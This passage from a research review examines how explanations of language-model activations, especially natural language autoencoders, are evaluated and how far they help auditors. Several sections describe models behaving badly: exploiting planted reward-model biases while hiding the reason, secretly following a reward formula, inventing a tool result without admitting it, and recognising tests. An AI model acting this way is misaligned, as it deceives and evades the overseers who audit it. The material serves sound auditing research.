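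A false claim can also be grounded because it is close to the truth. If the text has "alligator" where the source has "crocodile", the claim is wrong but still helps anyone who reads it in the ordinary way. Dingeto distinguishes such near misses from a private code by using a second, independent reconstructor, which only a near miss would help. With that reconstructor, the share of coded claims that were grounded fell from 53–89% to 8–23%.

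Dingeto concludes that researchers should train the model being explained, not only the pair that explains it. His method, RECAP, adds small linear predictors to the model during training. They try to read chosen facts from its activations, and their error becomes part of the training loss:

total loss = language-modelling loss + w × predictors' loss

Here w sets how much the predictors matter. The model then learns to store the chosen facts where a linear probe can find them. On the synthetic stories, this raised the language-modelling loss by only 0.001 nats. New verbalisers trained on these models reported the chosen facts correctly almost every time, and no codes appeared in any of the five runs. For the story about Mia, the text now included "forest" and "compass", and changing either word lowered r by more than 0.3.

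The results were weaker on Pythia-160M, a small language model trained on ordinary text. The verbaliser had to report which of 64 chosen words had occurred recently. About 44% of the words it named were correct, compared with 6% without RECAP, and grounded but false wording became less common but did not disappear. An independent probe was more accurate than the verbaliser, so Dingeto suggests using probes to check the verbaliser's claims. Such a probe was also more reliable than the reconstruction score when text was deliberately written to game that score.

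RECAP can't help with a model that has finished training, and it covers only the facts that somebody thought to choose. Most of the benefit also disappeared within 250 steps of further training without the predictors. RECAP also doesn't show that the model uses the stored facts, since swapping the activations barely changed its behavior.

### Choosing between a text and its rivals

An overseer who reads "the user asks about trademark compliance" needs to know that the subject is trademarks and not copyright. Denamganaï tests this by comparing several candidate texts. The reconstructor rebuilds an activation from each one, and the test selects the text whose rebuilt activation is closest to the real one.

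As the previous section reported, the correct text won all 320 comparisons with texts from other conversations, but only 60.2% of those with rivals that differed in one claim. Another model wrote these rivals by changing one claim in the correct text and keeping at least 96% of the wording. A rival was used only if a judge confirmed that the meaning had changed, and only 48% of attempts passed. With 35 cases and a standard error of 6.7 points, the 95% interval runs from about 47% to 73%, so the result is consistent with either guessing or a modest ability to tell the texts apart. If the rate stayed at 60.2%, about 58 cases would be enough to distinguish it from chance.

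The reconstructor should have an advantage over a human overseer, because it was trained with the verbaliser and the test compares its output with the real activation. Denamganaï therefore treats the score as an upper limit on what a person could get from the text. The proposed reason for the low score is that two texts that differ in one claim are almost the same string, so a reconstructor that responds smoothly to its input will turn them into almost the same activation. Training never penalises this, because the pair never has to reject a false alternative. Adding comparisons with false alternatives to the training objective is the natural remedy, but nobody has yet shown that it works.

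There is a problem with the label "correct", however. The test assumes that everything in the NLA's own text is true, but Lek and colleagues found that the source supported few of the claims made by the released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, the model family used in the line-up. If the original claim was already false, the line-up compares two false claims, and there is no right answer. Suppose that a fifth of the original claims were true. A reconstructor that always preferred a true claim and otherwise chose at random would win

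0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 50% = 60%

of the comparisons. The low score might therefore come from false claims in the original text rather than from a reconstructor that can't tell true from false. A better test would use only original claims that the conversation supports.

Denamganaï also checked for private wording by having another model paraphrase the text. Paraphrasing moved the rebuilt activation only 2.1% as far as switching to another conversation's text did. Like the paraphrase tests in the previous section, this check would miss a code in which "market" means "forest".

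### Claims that the source can't settle

The claims that matter most to an auditor tend to be about what the model knows or why it acted, and these can't be checked against the source. Sometimes a researcher can design an experiment that reveals the answer. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* used a misleading hint. Qwen3-8B saw 30 multiple-choice questions with a black square next to the right option, then one with the square next to a wrong option. If the model got the last question wrong, the researchers removed the square and asked again. A changed answer meant that the hint had influenced the first answer. A judge then had to decide from the NLA text alone whether the hint had influenced the model.

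The judge's performance on this test improved during the first 100 training steps but not over the remaining 400. The researchers suggest that an activation may hold little information about what the model would have done in other circumstances. In a second test, a broken tool made a clerical task impossible, and the researchers kept the cases in which the model made up a result without admitting it. NLA texts sometimes contained phrases such as "mock license records". But scores varied too much between training runs for the researchers to compare NLAs with this test.

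When no such experiment is available, the researcher can edit the claim and see whether the model's behaviour changes to match, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did when they changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the text for the couplet. If Δ is the difference between the activations rebuilt from the edited and the original text, they replaced the model's real activation h at the line break with

h + α ‖h‖ Δ / ‖Δ‖

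where α sets the strength of the change. If h has length 10 and α is 0.5, the added part has length 5. Using the difference means that errors common to both rebuilt activations cancel out.

At α = 0.5 and above, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit", but the steering succeeded only about half the time and some lines were garbled, such as one that ended "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". The intervention worked better on Claude Haiku 3.5, with an NLA for the layer where earlier research had located the planning. In that model, replacing the whole activation with the one rebuilt from the edited text consistently produced "mouse".

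This is good evidence that the direction behind the word "rabbit" in the text affects the rhyme. But the edited text contained the word "mouse", so the added direction might have made the model more likely to say "mouse" whether or not it had planned anything.

A second experiment avoids that problem. The user asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model always gave an odd number without the formula, but with it almost always gave an even one and never mentioned the reward. The NLA text included the statement that even numbers earned a reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the text, averaged the resulting direction over five versions of it, and added that average direction at the end of the formula. The model then gave odd numbers more often than it did with a random direction, and it always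 answered with a number.

The edit contained neither the answer nor the word "odd", so it can't have worked by promoting a particular word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the text captured what the model believed about its situation before it chose a number. Šekrst and Geld offer a weaker reading, in which the added direction carries the content of the edit and the model may have responded as it would to a prompt that said even numbers were penalised. The experiment would then show that the state affects the choice, but not whether the state is a belief, a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards a certain output.

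The effect is also fragile. How often the model gives even numbers depends strongly on the size of the reward in the formula and on small details of the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could not reproduce the original behaviour through Anthropic's public interface. A useful extra control for either experiment would be to edit an unrelated claim in the same text, such as the white jacket in the couplet, and check that the rhyme or the number doesn't change in the same way.

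### Three tests of suspected evaluation awareness

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked the claim that a model suspects a test by varying the conditions and seeing whether the NLA texts changed as expected. They picked 50 random tokens from each of the model's responses and had a grader read the NLA text for each one. They counted the whole transcript as aware if any of the 50 texts indicated that the model recognised a test. Two of the researchers graded 186 texts by hand and agreed with the grader on 97% of them.

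| What they changed | Expected effect on measured awareness | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Test transcripts instead of real use | Higher on tests | Above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, against 4% for real coding sessions |
| Added or subtracted a direction for "this is a test" | Up when added, down when subtracted | As expected on all six evaluations |
| Rewrote the test prompts to be more realistic | Lower | Equal or lower on all eleven evaluations |

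On seven of the ten evaluations above 5%, the model's responses never mentioned suspecting a test, so someone reading only the responses would have missed what the NLA detected.

The comparison with real use depends on the method's false alarm rate. Each transcript gives the grader 50 chances to make an error, so if it wrongly flagged 1 text in 1,000, about 5% of transcripts would count as aware. At 1 in 100, 39% would, so 97% agreement on single texts isn't enough to trust the totals. The coding sessions are a better check, because only 2 of 50 counted as aware and both were conversations about designing evaluations. But 2 out of 50 is compatible with a true rate of almost 14%, so a score just above 5% on a test means little by itself.

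Adding a direction gives the cleanest result, because the transcripts come from the same evaluations each time. The researchers got the direction by comparing the model's activations on two matched prompts, one of which said the model was being tested. The result shows that the NLA can report a representation of testing when someone strengthens it, but is less informative about whether the model forms that representation unaided. The evidence from realistic prompts is weaker, because several of the differences were within the noise and awareness can't fall much when it starts near zero.

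Some of the NLA texts name the benchmark or describe a typical exam question, which fits Šekrst and Geld's objection that the state may reflect only benchmark formatting. The verbaliser might also add the conclusion itself. If the activation encodes only "multiple-choice chemistry question" and the verbaliser writes "evaluation", the text describes a suspicion that isn't in the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that the verbaliser could make such inferences, although they think this is less likely when it is given only one activation than when a model is given the whole transcript.

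They also warn that a score of 20% doesn't mean the model thinks there is a 20% chance that it is being tested. The score would change with the number of tokens sampled. On the blackmail evaluation, the NLA measure was lower than the share of responses in which the model openly voiced suspicion, apparently because 50 random tokens from several thousand often missed the relevant passage. An auditor can use the measure to compare two versions of a test, but a low score doesn't show that the model mistook the test for real use.

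## Testing whether a language model can predict behaviour from the explanation

An explanation can agree fully with its source and still not help anyone predict what the model will do. To test this directly, researchers give the explanation to a second language model, ask it to predict the explained model's behaviour, and compare the prediction with what the model did. The judge in Lek and colleagues' study acted as a simulated reader of this kind, answering questions from NLA text alone. Such readers are cheap enough to run on thousands of explanations. But because the reader is a capable language model, a good score may come from information learned in training rather than from the explanation.

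### Predicting a neuron's activations

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), at OpenAI, introduced the best-known version in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. It works in three steps:

1. GPT-4 reads passages on which a neuron responds strongly, with the activation shown beside each token, and writes a short label.
2. GPT-4 then sees only the label and some text, and predicts the neuron's activation on each token on a scale from 0 to 10.
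3. The label's score is the correlation between the predicted and the real activations.

If sᵢ is the simulated activation on token i, aᵢ is the real one, and s̄ and ā are their averages, then

ρ = Σ(sᵢ − s̄)(aᵢ − ā) / √( Σ(sᵢ − s̄)² × Σ(aᵢ − ā)² )

A perfect label scores 1 and a useless one scores about 0. Doubling every simulated value leaves the score, ρ, unchanged, so it measures how well the simulation matches the pattern of the activations, not their size. After the best rescaling, the simulated values explain ρ² of the variance in the real activations, so a score of 0.8 corresponds to 64%.

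The score also depends heavily on the test text. Take a neuron like the one from the first section, which responds to "Colorado" and occasionally to "tornado". Suppose its activation is 10 on those words and 0 on all others, and the simulator follows the label exactly on 100 tokens:

| Words in the test text | Label | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 4 "Colorado", 1 "tornado" | "Colorado" | 0.89 |
| 1 "Colorado", 4 "tornado" | "Colorado" | 0.44 |
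| 4 "Colorado", 1 "tornado", 16 other state names | "US states" | 0.34 |

Without the other state names, the label "US states" would also score 0.89, even though it is much too broad. Passages chosen because the neuron responds strongly to them rarely reveal that a label is too broad, so Bills and colleagues also scored labels on random passages.

"Language models can explain neurons in language models" labelled all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL's feed-forward layers. Just over 1,000 labels, or about 0.3%, scored 0.8 or more. Most scored poorly, and so did labels written by people. A low score can mean that the label is wrong, that the simulator is weak, or that the neuron has no short description.

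### Cheaper scores, and what they miss

Predicting a number for every token takes a lot of compute when an autoencoder has millions of features. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, replaced the numbers with yes-or-no questions. In detection, a language model gets the label and several passages and predicts which passages activate the feature. In fuzzing, some words in each passage are highlighted, and the language model judges whether the feature is active on those words.

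Detection doesn't test whether a label fits the right words. If a feature responds to the word "God" but is labelled "religious text", a reader can pick out the right passages without knowing which word activates the feature. Fuzzing is more likely to expose the mistake, because the reader has to judge the highlighted words.

The passages that don't activate the feature serve as the baseline. A reader that accepts 80% of the activating passages and rejects all the others has a balanced accuracy of 90%, the average of 80% and 100%, while a reader that accepts everything gets 50%. Close alternatives make the test harder, as distractors do in translation tests, so passages about other US states would be a better test of "Colorado" than unrelated ones.

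By 2026, researchers could download automated feature labels. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, used existing labels from Neuronpedia for the features of both autoencoders they tested. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues still count working out what a feature means as a difficulty with sparse autoencoders.

A label can also predict when a neuron activates without describing how the neuron affects the model's behaviour. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested the two separately in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*. Their observational test checks whether a neuron activates on all the text the label refers to, and on no other text. Their intervention test changes the neuron's activation and checks whether the model's behaviour changes with respect to the labelled concept.

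They applied both tests to GPT-4's labels for GPT-2 XL. Even the labels in which GPT-4 was most confident had high error rates, and changing the neurons had little or none of the effect the labels implied. A high simulation score is therefore no reason to expect that editing a neuron will control the model. The weak effects don't show that every label was wrong, because if ten neurons jointly represent "Colorado", changing one may do almost nothing even though its label is correct.

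### Explanations that give away the answer

A simulated reader can also predict the model's output instead of its activations. One score is how much more accurately the reader predicts the output when it gets the explanation as well as the input. An explanation can do well on this score just by stating the answer, which was also a weakness of the early scores for written reasons.

Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) proposed a correction in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*. They give the reader the explanation without the input. If it can already predict the model's output, the explanation leaks. The researchers then calculate the improvement separately for leaking and non-leaking explanations and average the two:

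LAS = ½ × (G_leaking + G_non-leaking)

where G is the reader's accuracy with input and explanation, minus its accuracy with the input alone. Suppose that 80 of 100 explanations leak:

| | Cases | Input only | Input and explanation | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking | 80 | 60% | 95% | +35 points |
| Non-leaking | 20 | 50% | 45% | −5 points |

The ordinary improvement is 0.8 × 35 − 0.2 × 5 = 27 points. The adjusted score is (35 − 5) / 2 = 15 points. The adjustment gives the 20 non-leaking cases as much weight as the 80 leaking ones, which makes the score noisy when one group is small. Leaking explanations still make up half the score, so a researcher should report both gains as well as their average.

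A translation of an activation shouldn't score lower for stating the answer (see the section on information), but it matters where the verbaliser got that answer.

### Readers and verbalisers that already know

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tests whether descriptions of activations contain information that requires access to the model's internals. It studies two methods that predate NLAs. Patchscopes inserts one token's activation into a model with no special training. Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) trains a verbaliser to answer questions about the activations of a whole passage.

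Earlier work had evaluated these methods on questions such as which currency a country uses or which sport an athlete plays. Li and colleagues added a baseline that those evaluations lacked, in which the same model gets the original text and the question but no activations. Average accuracy over six kinds of question was:

| What the model receives | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Activations, with LIT | 64% | 61% |
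| One activation, with Patchscopes | 38% | 27% |
| The original text only | 64% | 68% |

These questions therefore can't show that a method reads anything beyond the input. To test whether recovering the input would be enough, Li and colleagues trained a separate model to reconstruct the text from Llama's activations, then had an ordinary Llama model answer from the reconstruction. With activations from every token, this approach also averaged 64%. A verbaliser could get the same score by reconstructing the text and answering from its own general knowledge.

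To separate the verbaliser's knowledge from the target model's, researchers invented people with favourite foods, sports and so on, and trained the target model on their biographies. When the facts fitted stereotypes suggested by the names, LIT identified Llama's answer for a person's country of origin 72% of the time. When they shuffled the facts among the people, this fell to 3%. With entirely made-up names and attributes, both methods scored 0% on every question.

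Teaching the verbaliser the made-up facts raised its scores. But Li and colleagues then paired that verbaliser with a target model that had never learned them. Averaged over the six attributes, accuracy hardly changed:

| Verbaliser knows the facts, and the target model... | Patchscopes | LIT |
|---|---|---|
| also knows them | 35% | 24% |
| doesn't know them | 37% | 27% |

The second row is strong evidence that the answers came from the verbaliser, since the target lacked the information. The 0% scores are harder to interpret, because the knowledgeable target's activations may have held little of this information in a readable form. A linear probe trained on those activations averaged only 25%, with at most ten possible answers per attribute. The experiments were also limited to models with about 8 billion parameters. But the same test applies to an NLA's verbaliser, which is also a full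 language model.

A verbaliser usually reads its own model's activations better than another model's. When Ministral read Llama's activations with LIT, its accuracy was at most 20% on any kind of question, while Llama scored between 41% and 84% on its own activations. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) argues that this kind of advantage follows from the architecture, because a model already works in its own representational space, while another model has to learn how that space corresponds to its own. On this view, the advantage is not evidence that a model can introspect.

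### Would this edit change the answer?

An auditor who has the transcript needs to know whether an explanation adds anything to it. Karvonen and colleagues built a large test of this called CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits). In one case, a user asked Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, to explain code containing the function randomNum(max, min), which multiplies a random number by the first value, rounds down and adds the second. Gemma's answer gave the range of randomNum(10, 2) as 2 to 9, but the real range is 2 to 11. The model made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 responses, and in 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the parameters "a" and "b".

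They collected such cases automatically:

1. The model answers thousands of prompts, mostly from real user conversations, 30 times each.
2. Claude Opus 4.6 looks for unexpected behaviour and writes a yes-or-no question for detecting it in a response.
3. Opus edits the prompt in roughly 10 to 15 ways, and another model measures how often the behaviour occurs after each edit.
4. A judge checks whether the experiments support the proposed cause.

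The test then gives a reader a transcript, a behaviour and an edit, and asks whether the edit would change the behaviour's frequency by at least 30 percentage points. The correct answer is "yes" if the measured change was at least 50 points, and "no" if it was at most 15. Karvonen and colleagues left out the cases in between. The "no" cases are not easy to spot, because Opus had selected those edits as promising.

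With 30 responses before an edit and 30 after, the standard error of the change can reach 13 points, so the real change could be 30 points when the measured change is 15. To reduce such errors, the researchers reran the edits and kept the roughly 90% of cases that reproduced. They also removed cases where the cause was vague or the edit changed several things at once. For Gemma, this left 1,294 of 4,433 cases.

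The baseline reader sees only the transcript. Other readers can also use one of three tools up to five times: an activation oracle, an NLA, or a sparse autoencoder with labelled features. None of them may run the edit or alter the model's activations, because that would amount to doing the experiment. This table gives their AUROC, the chance of ranking a random "yes" case above a random "no" case:

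| Reader's information | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With NLA | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any reader, and two tools made Gemini's predictions clearly worse. For Opus, varying the number of tool calls and token positions changed the score by between −0.012 and +0.004, and every 95% interval included zero. Having Claude Fable 5 optimise the prompts and settings overnight didn't help either. The result was the same for Qwen3-8B, with and without written reasoning, and on the full set of Gemma cases before filtering.

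The readers did use what the tools gave them. NLA text made Opus more likely to answer that an edit wouldn't matter, which lowered its accuracy from 73% to 63% on "yes" cases, where the edit did matter, and raised it from 74% to 81% on "no" cases. In one "yes" case, Gemma had to look up a streamer's goals, but the user hadn't named a channel, so it copied "xqc" from the default setting of an unrelated tool. Because xqc is a famous streamer and the NLA text described generating examples of famous streamers, Opus wrongly predicted that changing the default would make no difference.

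NLA texts usually mentioned both the thing edited and the behaviour, but rarely connected them. Only 3 of 479 "yes" cases had a text stating that one caused the other. Weaker clues appeared in 47% of the "yes" cases and 30% of the "no" cases. But adding them to the transcript-only prediction raised AUROC by only 0.001, so the reader could apparently find the same clues in the transcript.

This is good evidence that these tools, as they stood in August 2026, didn't help strong readers with this task. The tools' descriptions may still have been accurate, since an accurate description can repeat what the transcript already makes clear. Nobody knows the highest achievable score, because some effects may be impossible to predict without running the edit. Karvonen and colleagues chose behaviours that a change of prompt can explain, but auditors most need help where no such experiment exists. Karvonen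 and colleagues see the result as a bad sign for those harder cases, and suggest that the causal link may be missing from activations or that current tools may fail to extract it.

Models also explained their own behaviour after being trained on the causes that CHIVE had found. These explanations helped weak readers predict the effects of edits but made strong readers' predictions less accurate, because the explanations contained confident, specific predictions that were often wrong. Testing only weak readers would have made the training look successful.

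Older Claude models could often guess the causes that researchers had found with NLAs, which weakens one possible defence of NLAs, that they are for suggesting hypotheses rather than choosing between them. Karvonen and colleagues checked four published discoveries made with NLAs, including the language switching in Claude Opus 4.6. They described each behaviour to two older Claude models and asked for five possible causes. For every model and behaviour, the published cause was among the first three guesses in at least 6 of 10 attempts. One of the four discoveries, the planning of rhymes, is weaker evidence because earlier research had already reported it in another Claude model, so the older models might have known about it. The test also didn't cover using an NLA to find strange behaviour that nobody has noticed yet.

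### When better reconstruction stops helping

Bazzani and Mossing, in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, built tests closer to an auditor's work. For the first, they chose facts about an author that Qwen3-8B might use to predict text but can't readily report: a blogger's age, a book's period and the native language of someone writing in English. They removed documents that gave the fact away. As described earlier, Qwen was usually better at naming these facts from NLA text than from the document.

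Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen when it read the documents directly, so the NLA text can add little for an auditor who has Opus. The test shows that an NLA can reveal knowledge that Qwen fails to report, but testing a stronger model would require different questions.

The test of misleading hints described in the previous section resembles CHIVE because it depends on what the model would have done without the hint. It used 438 wrong answers that the hint had caused and 438 that it hadn't, matched for difficulty. Scores stopped improving early in training, and changing the NLA's design didn't help much. The same was true of guessing a blogger's age. Opus also had difficulty guessing age from the text, so the activations may hold little information about it.

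The researchers used their third test, in which Qwen invents a result after a tool fails, to study a cheaper way of reading long transcripts. The NLA reads the average of several neighbouring activations instead of a single one. Averaging made the invention easier to detect until the window grew longer than the invented passage. In another test, where a model hides a secret word, averaging made the word harder to detect because it was mostly detectable at a single position. An auditor who averages activations to save money may therefore find it easier to detect information spread across a passage but harder to detect information concentrated at one position.

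Bazzani and Mossing tracked six of their scores and two others over 500 steps of reinforcement learning, averaging 12 training runs. Every score improved greatly in the first 100 steps. The scores for revealing a secret word, or a concept that researchers had added to the activations, kept improving for most of the rest of training. But two scores fell while reconstruction was still improving. One was for identifying a book's period, and the other was for naming a technique that Qwen might have used to solve a mathematics problem when it had to answer immediately.

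They suggest that information useful for rebuilding the activation displaces information useful to an auditor. That is plausible, because each text is limited to 150 tokens, though they didn't test it directly. The mathematics score is an imperfect measure of what the model was doing, since the judge accepts any plausible technique. Even so, someone who stops training when FVE is highest may get a worse NLA for a particular audit than one from several hundred steps earlier. It is safer to choose the stopping point with tests that resemble the intended use.

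### Finding a planted motive

NLAs did better in an auditing game, where researchers give a model a hidden motive and an auditor tries to discover it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 from earlier research. Its training data included documents about a fictional Oxford paper listing 52 supposed biases in reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. One bias was a preference for recipes containing chocolate. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of the biases while hiding the reason.

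The auditor was an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. It could talk to the model and, depending on the condition, use an NLA, a sparse autoencoder or a search of the training data. To succeed, the auditor had to establish that the model knew it was exploiting documented biases of reward models, not just list the odd behaviours.

Anthropic reports that agents with an NLA won 12% to 15% of the time without access to the training data. Agents without an NLA won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, and the NLA text described this as "known reward model biases". The NLA's own training data didn't include the documents about the Oxford paper.

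The improvement is real, but the agents still failed at least 85% of the time. NLAs didn't help them find significantly more of the odd behaviours. When agents could search the earlier training data, which contained the fictional paper, they did well without an NLA, and adding one didn't help.

Some of the researchers' choices may also have favoured the NLA. They placed it at a layer where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias, and explanations from NLAs at a later layer didn't mention reward models. An auditor with an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to pick. The researchers also changed the grading rules to give credit for evidence from the model's internals, because they thought the old rules undervalued it. They checked the new rules against 22 reports that two of them had graded by hand.

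The contrast with CHIVE probably arises because the reader had to find a different kind of clue. Karvonen and colleagues point out that narrow training often leaves conspicuous content in activations that has no source in the prompt. For example, a reference to reward models stands out in a conversation about omelettes. In CHIVE, the cause is an ordinary part of the prompt, such as a parameter name, and the reader has to work out that it matters.

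Li and colleagues' experiments raise a further doubt about how the NLA succeeded. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built its verbaliser from the altered Haiku model, so the verbaliser had also learned about the fictional paper. The activation might have encoded only "chocolate in a recipe", and the verbaliser might have added the rest. The auditor would still have found a true fact about the model, but the text would be wrong about what the model was representing at that moment. To help settle this, researchers could give the same verbaliser activations from an ordinary Haiku 3.5 model writing a chocolate recipe. If the text still mentioned known reward-model biases, that knowledge would have to come from the verbaliser.

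## Testing whether people can predict behaviour from the explanation

To measure how much an explanation helps people, researchers ask them to predict what a model will do, with and without the explanation. A model reader's score doesn't show how much a human auditor would gain, because model readers are attentive and well informed, while a person may skim the explanation, misread a number or trust a confident sentence too much.

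Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, distinguished three levels of evaluation by how close they are to real use:

- **Application-grounded:** the intended users do the real task, such as doctors making diagnoses.
- **Human-grounded:** people, often without special expertise, do a simplified task, such as predicting a model's output.
- **Functionally grounded:** a formal score replaces people altogether.

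Loss recovered, FVE and scores from model readers belong to the functionally grounded level. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider such scores most appropriate once experiments with people have validated them.

### Designing the study

Researchers testing whether NLA text helps people predict a chatbot's behaviour first choose a task. In forward simulation, people predict the model's output for a given input. In counterfactual simulation, they see an input and its output, then predict what the model will do when the input is edited. Researchers could also ask people to find the model's mistakes, which is closer to an auditor's job.

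People can do well on a prediction task by knowing the subject rather than the model. If a model is right 81% of the time, someone who knows the subject can predict 81% of its outputs by always giving the right answer, without understanding the model. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, used equal numbers of right and wrong outputs, which reduces that strategy's accuracy to 50%. They also required people to answer every question, because if people could skip questions, an explanation that covers only a few inputs would look good.

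The test also needs a control, in which people answer the same questions without explanations. If the same people answer first without explanations and then with them, they may improve just because they have seen the material twice. Randomly assigning people to separate groups avoids this. A pilot without explanations is also worth running before the main study. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed a study in which people judged the sentiment of reviews with an AI's help, and found that most of the explanations offered almost nothing that people couldn't already work out. A pilot could have revealed this in advance.

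The researchers also need to compare the explanation with a baseline that is easy to produce. For NLA text, this could be a one-line summary of the transcript or a few similar prompts with the model's responses. If the baseline helps people predict the model's behaviour just as much, there is little reason to read activations for this purpose. Doshi-Velez and Kim also recommend a comparison with explanations written by people, at least in tests of real tasks.

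Participants should resemble the intended readers. Online workers are cheap and suit simple visual tasks, but a tool for auditors should eventually be tested with auditors. Hase and Bansal recruited students who had taken a course in computer science or statistics, because some explanations involved probabilities, and screened out those who didn't understand the procedure.

The sample size depends mainly on the smallest improvement that matters. For a standard test with a 5% false alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, each of two groups needs about

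n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

answers, where p₁ and p₂ are the accuracies without and with explanations. Detecting a rise from 60% to 70% takes about 350 answers per group, while a rise from 60% to 62% takes about 9,300. The formula assumes independent answers, but one person's answers tend to be alike. If each person gives 20 answers with a correlation of 0.1, the study needs 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9 times as many. For the 10-point rise, that is about 1,000 answers from just over 50 people in each group. The study also needs many different explanations, since a thousand answers about the same three texts reveal little about other texts.

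Finally, the explanation must not reveal the output that people are asked to predict. Some explanations do, because they include the model's predicted probability. In Hase and Bansal's forward test, people studied 16 explained examples and then predicted outputs for different inputs, without explanations and without looking back. This prevents leaks, whereas researchers who use models as readers can adjust for them afterwards. But the forward test also depends on memory, and some participants found it hard to retain what they had learned. In the counterfactual test, people could keep the explanation in view because it concerned the original input, and they were predicting the output for an edited one.

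### Which explanations helped

Hase and Bansal used two classification tasks. In one, a model judged whether an excerpt from a film review was positive. In the other, it judged from someone's personal details whether they earned more than $50,000 a year. The researchers compared five kinds of explanation:

- LIME approximates the model near one input with a simple weighted sum, and shows the weights of a few words or other features.
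- Anchor gives a rule, such as "the review contains 'bittersweet'", under which the prediction will very probably stay the same.
- Prototype shows the most similar of a set of typical examples, with the features that matter most to the match.
- Decision Boundary edits the input step by step until the prediction changes.
- Composite combines the other four.

Thirty-two students gave 2,166 answers. Before they saw explanations, they correctly predicted 71% of outputs on the income dataset and 63% on the review dataset. The table shows the change in accuracy after they saw explanations, in percentage points with 95% intervals. The first two columns combine forward and counterfactual tests, and the third combines both datasets.

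| Explanation | Incomes | Reviews | Edited inputs only | Average rating on incomes (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +11.3 ± 8.8 | +1.0 ± 9.6 | +5.3 ± 10.6 | 5.4 |
| Anchor | +5.0 ± 8.6 | +1.7 ± 9.4 | +5.7 ± 7.9 | 5.0 |
| Prototype | +1.7 ± 10.1 | +3.7 ± 9.7 | +9.5 ± 8.6 | 4.2 |
| Decision Boundary | +5.3 ± 10.1 | −1.9 ± 13.3 | +2.5 ± 11.6 | 4.6 |
| Composite | +0.3 ± 10.3 | +3.8 ± 11.1 | +7.4 ± 9.4 | 5.1 |

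Only LIME's improvement on incomes and Prototype's on edited inputs were statistically significant. Even these may be due to chance, because Hase and Bansal made ten comparisons by dataset and ten by type of test. Ten independent comparisons of useless explanations would produce at least one significant result about 40% of the time. Prototype is also a separate model, so people who used it were predicting a different network. The confidence intervals are wide enough that some of the other methods may help too, and Hase and Bansal advise caution.

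In one case where the explanation failed, the model had judged "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" to be positive. Participants had to predict its judgement after several words changed, including "bittersweet" to "teary". The Anchor rule applied only to reviews containing "bittersweet", so it didn't help them predict the new judgement. The model judged the edited review negative, and only 7 of 13 responses were right after people had seen explanations.

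Ratings were a poor guide to which explanations helped. Participants scored each explanation from 1 to 7 on the question "Does this explanation show me why the system thought what it did?" On the income data, Composite had the second-highest rating but raised accuracy by only 0.3 points. When Hase and Bansal compared ratings with individual answers in the counterfactual test, they found no clear relationship. On the reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points, so a weak relationship is possible. Even so, asking people to rate an explanation can't replace testing whether it helps them predict the model's behaviour.

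Studies of heat maps have found similar results. Morcos and Leavitt cite one in which heat maps didn't help people predict a network's answers to questions about images, and another in which they helped only slightly with new images.

### Predicting what activates a unit

Researchers can also test whether people can predict how a single part of a network behaves. A feature visualisation is a synthetic image that an algorithm adjusts until it activates one unit of a vision network as strongly as possible. Supporters of the method claim that the image isolates what makes the unit respond. Photographs are more ambiguous because a dog's eye, for example, usually appears with the rest of the dog's face, and the unit could be responding to either.

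Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested that claim in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*. They took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and made two copies, each with a square covering a different part. Participants had to pick the copy that activated the unit more. Each group could consult a different set of nine reference images, except for a control group, which had none. Each group had 50 online workers, and two of the researchers also took every version of the test.

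| Reference images | Online workers | Two researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Feature visualisations | 67% ± 4 | 69% ± 5 |
| Photographs that activate the unit | 67% ± 3 | 73% ± 3 |
| Some of each | 67% ± 3 | 68% ± 4 |
| Photographs blurred except for one patch | 66% ± 3 | 70% ± 4 |
| None | 60% ± 3 | 62% ± 3 |

The paper's abstract gives 68% for feature visualisations, but this doesn't change the conclusion. The visualisations helped people, but ordinary photographs, which are easier to produce, helped just as much.

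The control group also shows that 50% is the wrong baseline, because people can guess that covering the main object matters more than covering empty sky. Always choosing the copy whose covered patch had less contrast gave the right answer 63% of the time, without any reference images. People who saw the visualisations did only about 4 points better. The experiment tests just one kind of intervention, and a square of fixed size can't always isolate the detail that matters.

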